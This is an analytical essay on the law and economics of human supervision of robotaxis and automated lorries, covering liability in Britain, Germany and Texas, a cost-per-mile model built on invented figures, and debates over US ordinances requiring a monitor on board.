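Suppose the car in Austin had hit a child after the remote worker wrongly told it that the school bus wasn't loading. Now suppose the same thing happened in Britain and Germany, on streets where local law required the car to wait.

In Britain the child's family would claim from the car's insurer. Under a 2018 law, in force since April 2021, insurers are directly liable for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault (39 Essex Chambers, *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The family wouldn't have to prove whether the worker, the question or the software was to blame, because the insurer would argue about that later with the operator and the manufacturer. The 2018 law should already cover the driverless pilots, because the government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot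 scheme* provides for listing approved vehicles under it.

Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, the regulator could also act against the licensed operator over its remote staff and against the self-driving entity over the car's behaviour. The worker would probably not face a driving charge, because the car was still controlling its own motion. English law has no general offence of carelessly injuring someone, though prosecutors might try to bring a charge under health and safety law.

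Britain has not settled whether a car should be allowed to ask a remote worker such a question. The Department for Transport thinks remote assistance should not be safety critical, but an answer that sends a car past a loading school bus plainly is. If the operator licensing rules adopt that principle strictly, asking the question would breach them. If they don't, somebody will have to decide how much a car can depend on a worker before it no longer counts as driving itself.

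In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable to the child without proof of fault, up to a legal limit. For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the company running it. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. But the supervisor is personally liable for negligence, and negligently injuring someone is a crime, so a supervisor in Germany faces more legal risk than one in Britain. The supervisor's best defence would be that the car's picture was poor or its question was ambiguous.

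The manufacturer would have a problem too, because German law requires the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The manufacturer might reply that the supervisor only identified an object and didn't approve a manoeuvre. The law describes supervisors who judge proposed manoeuvres, and it's unclear how a court would treat a worker who gave the car a wrong fact and left it to choose the manoeuvre.

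In Texas the owner of the ADS would be responsible for the traffic violation. The definition of an operator doesn't determine who pays for the injury, so the family would rely on general law. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and the family could add a product liability claim over the badly designed question. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, they could avoid most of this because an attentive human driver would have waited for the bus. The manufacturer would pay whether the mistake began with the worker or the software.

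The Austin worker was in another state, answering a question about what the car's cameras showed. American courts have not settled what level of care a remote worker in that position owes to a child in the road. A prosecutor could consider charging the worker, as happened to the safety driver after the Tempe crash, but that driver was in the car and had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road.

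The law is even less certain if the worker is overseas and works for a contractor. In the United States, companies are often not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, although courts make exceptions for some dangerous work and for duties that a company can't delegate. An American family might have to litigate whether the company is responsible for its contractor before reaching the question about the bus. Britain's transport department has already said that the operator will stay responsible.

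## How to decide whether a form of supervision is worth its cost

A supervisory role can be clear in law and still be a poor use of money. Passengers pay for supervision through higher fares, or go without a service that supervision makes too expensive to run, and a company might prevent more crashes by spending the same money on software. Seven questions help to rule out roles that can't work, and a short calculation gives a rough value per mile for those that remain.

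### Seven questions in order

1. What purpose does the role serve? A role that exists to protect jobs may succeed without preventing a single crash, so the purpose determines what counts as success.
2. Is there time? A remote worker can decide what a stopped car should do about a school bus, but can't stop a moving car from hitting a child who runs out between parked vehicles.
3. Can the person see what matters? This covers the camera view, the wording of any question and knowledge of what the vehicle is about to do.
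4. Does the role still work when many vehicles need help at once? A shared remote team can fail here, because a power cut makes hundreds of cars ask together. A person in each car doesn't have that problem.
5. Could better automation or a safe stop do the same job? Emergency braking never gets bored, and a car that waits for a bus to leave doesn't need an answer from anyone.
6. What harm do wrong interventions cause? A needless stop at walking pace costs a few seconds, whereas wrong permission to drive on can kill someone.
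7. Does the law match duty to power? Anyone who must prevent a harm, or pay for it, should have had a real chance to prevent it.

The questions about time and sight come early because they are easy to answer, often with a stopwatch and a look at the worker's screen. The legal question comes last because duties are worth drafting only if the role should exist.

A supervisory role that fails one of the questions may still be worth keeping. For example, a dispatcher may be unable to stop a robotaxi that is already driving over fire hoses, but an order closing the street five minutes earlier might have kept it away.

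### What a supervisor is worth per mile

For a role meant to prevent harm, the value of supervising one mile of driving is

V = (h × n × t × r × H) − W − C

- h is the hazard rate, meaning how often per mile the vehicle would cause harm unless a person intervened.
- n is the chance that the person notices the hazard.
- t is the chance that someone who has noticed it acts in time.
- r is the chance that someone who acts in time does the right thing.
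- H is the average harm that a rescue avoids, in dollars.
- W is the harm per mile from wrong interventions.
- C is the cost of the supervision per mile.

The chance of rescue is the product of n, t and r. It can't be higher than the lowest of the three, so a supervisor who notices every hazard but is in time for only one in ten will prevent at most a tenth of the harm.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that robotaxis average 20 miles an hour and meet one hazard every 100,000 miles, and that each hazard would do $200,000 of harm. Without supervision, the harm averages $2 a mile. A supervisor on board costs $30 an hour, or $1.50 a mile. A remote worker costs the same per hour but is shared among 40 vehicles, so the cost is $0.0375 a mile.

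| Invented figures | Supervisor on board | Remote help for 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance of acting in time | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of acting correctly | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of rescue | 0.405 | 0.098 |
| Harm avoided per mile | $0.81 | $0.196 |
| Cost per mile | $1.50 | $0.0375 |
| Value per mile before wrong interventions | −$0.69 | +$0.16 |

The supervisor on board prevents four times as much harm as remote help but costs 40 times as much. In this example, remote help is worth paying for even though it fails in nine hazards out of ten.

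Small changes to the inputs can reverse these results. An on-board supervisor would just break even at $16 an hour. At $30 an hour, the supervisor would pay for itself if hazards came more often than once every 54,000 miles, which is a good reason to put safety drivers in cars with new software. Remote help covers its cost only if each worker serves at least eight vehicles. At one worker for every three vehicles, the ratio Chinese regulators long required, it would cost $0.50 a mile.

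### Why the value falls when hazards become rarer

Now suppose the software improves until there is one hazard every million miles. The supervisor then prevents a tenth as much harm as before, for the same wage.

| Invented figures, one hazard per million miles | Supervisor on board | Remote help for 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per mile | $0.081 | $0.0196 |
| Cost per mile | $1.50 | $0.0375 |
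| Value per mile before wrong interventions | −$1.42 | −$0.02 |

No amount of training could make an on-board supervisor worth the cost, because even a perfect one would prevent only $0.20 of harm a mile. Remote help now also costs more than the harm it prevents, unless each worker can serve at least 77 vehicles. That may be realistic, since better software should also send fewer requests for help. Remote workers also get stuck cars moving, a benefit not included in the safety calculation.

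The table probably overstates the value of the supervisor on board, because it keeps the chance of noticing at 0.5 as hazards become rarer. At 20 miles an hour, one hazard per 100,000 miles means one every 5,000 hours, or every two and a half years of full-time work. One per million miles means one every 25 years. The research on vigilance found that people are worse at catching rare failures. If the chance of noticing fell to 0.2 at the lower rate, the supervisor would prevent about three cents of harm a mile, so making hazards ten times rarer would cut the value of the role by a factor of 25.

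How much the chance of noticing a problem falls depends on who has to notice it. A remote worker who waits for requests doesn't need to stay vigilant, because the vehicle's software has to detect the problem. But a worker who has confirmed 10,000 of the car's plans may confirm the next one without really looking, which lowers the chance that they act correctly.

### Counting mistakes and pricing the alternatives

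In the first example, remote workers prevent one $200,000 harm about every 1.02 million miles. If their wrong answers caused one such harm every 1.26 million miles, the whole benefit would disappear. A company that reports only its rescues therefore can't show that its remote team is useful. Prevented harms and caused harms are both too rare for a small fleet to measure from crashes, so it would also have to count lesser mistakes, such as wrong answers about stop arms.

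The comparison should also include automation. Suppose a $5 million software project would halve the hazards for 3,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. Spread over one year's driving, the project costs about three cents a mile and prevents $1 of harm a mile. It also halves the value of the supervisor on board, from $0.81 to about $0.41. A company or regulator should first work out what cheap automation can do, then calculate what a supervisor would add. Valuing the supervisor first would credit the role with preventing harm that the software could have prevented for much less.

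### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out accountability, because holding someone responsible after a crash doesn't prevent that crash. It also leaves out consent. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71 percent of Americans expressed at least some discomfort at the idea of riding in a self-driving car, as Rogelberg reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles...* (2026). Those people can take another taxi, but pedestrians can't choose which cars they share the street with. Average harm also doesn't show who gets hurt. A fleet could reduce total harm while shifting a larger share of the remaining harm onto children near schools.

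Accountability, a police officer's authority to stop a vehicle and a passenger's ability to get out are better treated as minimum requirements that every arrangement must meet before anyone compares costs. An economist could instead put a price on them and add them to the formula, but a company could then leave nobody answerable if doing so saved enough money.

But a requirement has no upper limit on its cost, and any interest group can present its own preference as one. It helps to specify the required result and leave the means open. If the rule is that somebody with power over the fleet must answer for every trip, a company can meet it with a named executive, insurance and good records. Requiring a person in every car costs $1.50 a mile in the example, and that person may have no power over the software that caused a crash.

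Requiring each person's consent is unworkable, because giving every pedestrian a veto would also rule out ordinary cars. The nearest workable substitute is a public decision, based on published data, that people can influence beforehand and reverse later. Jobs and public confidence are separate reasons for supervision, and a council that pays for them should say how much it is spending and on what.

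### Separating design effort from legal recognition

A supervisory role can merit design effort without needing legal recognition, and vice versa. Design effort is worthwhile if better equipment, training or staffing would make the role more effective or cheaper. Legal recognition is worthwhile if the role needs a power that a company might refuse to grant, or if existing law would put a duty or liability on the wrong person.

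| | Needs its own legal role | Needs no separate legal role |
|---|---|---|
| Worth design effort | A fire officer who has to move a driverless car | A remote worker who suggests a path round a parked lorry |
| Not worth much design effort | An official who suspends a fleet's permit | A robotaxi passenger expected to catch driving errors |

The fire officer needs a working way to move the car and the authority to use it. The remote worker needs clear pictures and a sensible question, but the company can answer for the result under rules that already apply to it. If the same worker starts steering the car, the role moves to the left-hand column, because someone is now driving and the law must identify who. The official needs a statute and access to data, but hardly any equipment in the vehicle. The passenger has too little time and too poor a view to catch errors, and a better screen or a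 legal duty would not change that enough to matter.

Legislators who don't consider design may require a form of supervision that people can't carry out. Engineers may likewise overlook the law and build an override panel that fire crews have no right to open.

### Rules that require a person on board

Several American legislatures and city councils have considered making companies put a person in every automated vehicle. In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed that each driverless taxi carry a licensed monitor with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration". MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) adds that monitors would have earned at least the minimum wage and the rule would have started in October 2027.

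The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, as Longworth reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Two weeks later its supporters won seven of the nine votes they needed to override him, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The supporters plan to try again.

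| Proposal | Who would have to be on board | How the requirement could end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis taxis, 2026 | A licensed monitor | The council could amend it | Vetoed |
| Boston commercial vehicles, 2025 | A "human safety operator" | The council would have to change the ordinance | No vote at the October 2025 hearing |
| California lorries, 2023 | A safety driver | After at least five years | Vetoed |
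| California lorries, 2024 | A safety operator | After a state report on whether to keep it | Vetoed |

Boston's proposal would ban commercial services until the city had studied their effects on traffic and employment. An advisory board that included four labour organisations would then recommend whether to allow them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that any permit would still have to require an operator on board. The city would therefore have decided the main question about supervision before doing the study. The councillor leading the review said the proposal needed more work before a vote, according to Claims Journal (2025).

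The argument has since moved to the Massachusetts state government. After unions objected, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services, Wilkins reported in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (2026). In November 2026 a group led by a former state transport secretary urged the state to put its transport department in charge of oversight now, before the vehicles become common, according to *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026).

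California's 2024 bill handled evidence better. It covered vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more and directed the state's motor vehicle department to report on crashes and times when the automation disengaged. In that report, the department had to recommend whether to remove, change or keep the requirement, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*.

### The safety argument

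Supporters of these rules can point to real incidents. A person at the wheel in Austin could have kept the car still while the bus loaded, and monitors could have driven stalled robotaxis out of fire engines' way during San Francisco's power cut. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic, told Boston's council that vehicles which freeze or fail to yield "could delay our lifesaving measures and kill people", as Cristantiello reported in *'Attack on our way of life'* (2025). On the fourth question, a person in every car clearly does better than a shared remote team.

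Putting a human monitor in each of the 829 Waymo cars in the area of the power cut for 12 hours a day, at $30 an hour, would have cost about $109 million a year. Extra staff on the emergency line, a rule that cars wait at the kerb and controls that fire crews can use would probably have prevented much of the trouble for far less.

Opponents cite crash rates. Waymo told Boston's council that its cars have five times fewer collisions that cause injury than human drivers do. Waymo has an interest in that figure, but Rogelberg reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars crash less often than those with human drivers. This is good evidence that a robotaxi isn't dangerous merely because nobody is at the wheel. It is weaker evidence about blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses, which seldom appear in crash statistics.

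A low crash rate also weakens the case for the monitor, who would have fewer crashes to prevent and less reason to keep watching. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that Phoenix Stremski, a Tesla owner at the Minneapolis hearing, described taking over in tricky conditions and said the car had once tried to drive into a 15-foot-deep ditch. A robotaxi monitor might go years without an incident like that to remind them to watch closely.

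The rules are fairly good at giving the person enough power. A Minnesota House of Representatives bill would require an operator who can monitor the vehicle "at all times" and take manual control immediately. This requirement would also exclude vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's, however safe they were.

Monitors do worse on liability. Minnesota's driving laws are mostly written for a driver who can take responsibility after a crash, and MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) describes accountability for driverless cars as unsettled. The police could hold a monitor responsible, but that person could be earning the minimum wage and answering for software someone else designed. If a city requires monitors, it should press for a state law that makes the company liable for the driving unless the monitor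 was reckless.

### The jobs argument

The Minneapolis sponsors openly sought to protect thousands of rideshare drivers as well as passengers. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told the council that his earnings support his family and local businesses. Council member Jamal Osman said money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Boston's campaign also cited both safety and jobs. A local Teamsters leader called driverless vehicles a threat to public safety and to professional drivers' livelihoods (Teamsters, 2025).

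A monitor requirement protects existing jobs mainly if it keeps driverless taxis out of the city. Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance a "de facto ban", and Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban". If they were right, the rideshare drivers would have kept their work, but no one would have been hired as a monitor. If Waymo had come anyway, the city would have gained minimum-wage monitoring jobs that the displaced drivers might not have got or wanted.

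A council could pay for the same aim directly. In the invented example, a monitor for a car that drives 50,000 miles a year costs $75,000. A levy of 20 cents a mile on that car would raise $10,000 for drivers who lose work and leave the company able to operate. Supporters of the monitor rule could fairly answer that many people want a job more than a payment, and that politicians can cut a compensation fund once the cars have arrived. Those are good reasons for an employment rule, but they don't depend on whether the monitor can prevent a crash.

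Forecasts of job losses don't settle whether a form of supervision is worth its cost. The head of California's Labor Federation estimated in 2023 that removing drivers from lorries would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 the Teamsters put the possible loss at around 400,000, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). The president of the American Trucking Associations told Congress that automated lorries won't displace drivers. All three claims come from groups with a stake in the decision.

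### The accessibility argument

Justin Salisbury, a blind resident of Minneapolis, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel rides suddenly, and wondered whether disability was the reason. In Boston, the head of the Carroll Center for the Blind said that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind passengers. A driverless taxi service could remove that problem and help people reach jobs they can't easily get to now.

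A monitor wouldn't necessarily bring the refusals back, because the company's software would assign the rides. The greater risk is that the monitor's wage would make the service too expensive to run, or raise fares beyond what many disabled people can afford.

Some passengers do need a person, however. Alfred Potter, a rideshare driver, told Boston's council about a 90-year-old man who needed to relieve himself halfway home from hospital. Potter found him somewhere to stop. A monitor might have done the same, but a rule aimed at helping such passengers would instead require companies to offer a trained attendant on request, including help from the door to the car. The attendant wouldn't have to watch the road.

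### California's lorries

Supervision costs less per mile in a lorry travelling at 60 miles an hour, where a wage of $30 an hour comes to $0.50 a mile. If the other figures in the first example stayed the same, the supervisor would prevent $0.81 of harm a mile and be worth the wage. With one hazard per million miles and a 0.2 chance of noticing, however, the average hazard would have to do more than $3 million of harm to justify the wage. A heavy lorry can do that much damage, but not every hazard would be so severe. The supervisor also needs rest, so the lorry would have to stop or carry two people, which adds to the cost.

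Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons for the two vetoes. The 2023 bill would have required safety drivers for at least five years. The Teamsters sponsored it and highway safety groups backed it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) replied that the motor vehicle department already monitors automated vehicles and can suspend permits. That is true, but suspending a permit only prevents later trips, so the state still needed evidence that the lorries could handle immediate danger themselves.

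The *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. California was therefore unusual, but this does not show that the other jurisdictions were right.

Legislators then tried a narrower rule, Assembly Bill 33, which would have required an operator in automated vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. Its author argued that human oversight matters most in neighbourhoods and business districts, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A person has more time to correct a slow van than a lorry at 60 miles an hour, so on that point the bill is easier to justify than the lorry bills. But supervision costs more per mile at delivery speeds. LegiScan's *CA AB33* records that the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file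 in September 2025.

In August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive permits to test heavy automated lorries in California, while the Teamsters sued to overturn the rules that allow such tests (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

California's legislature has also passed Senate Bill 1246, which would set statewide standards for remote operations, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese (*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill describes rules that would require remote workers to be in the United States and hold a California licence, and would regulate how many workers a passenger fleet needs. Staffing ratios deserve the most care because they determine the cost per mile. In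 the invented example, remote help would be worth paying for with a limit of 40 vehicles per worker, but not with a limit of five.

### When to let the person leave

A requirement for a person on board makes most sense while a company is new to a city or its software is untested there. For example, Minneapolis gets snow, which Waymo's cars rarely encounter in Phoenix. The law could drop the requirement once the company had shown that hazards were rare enough.

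In the invented example, the supervisor stops being worth the wage when hazards are rarer than one in 54,000 miles. If hazards arrive independently at exactly that rate, the chance of meeting none in m miles is

P = e^(−m/54,000)

which falls to 5 percent at about 162,000 miles. Ten cars driving 1,600 miles a day between them would cover that distance in a little over three months. A single hazard would mean driving further, and the miles would have to include winter. Such a short trial couldn't show that deaths were rare, so the company would need evidence from its other cities for that.

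The count shouldn't rely on how often supervisors take over. Nervous supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily, and inattentive ones miss hazards, which could make their fleet look safer than it is. Engineers would have to replay the recordings to work out what the car would have done by itself, and someone outside the company should check a sample of the recordings.
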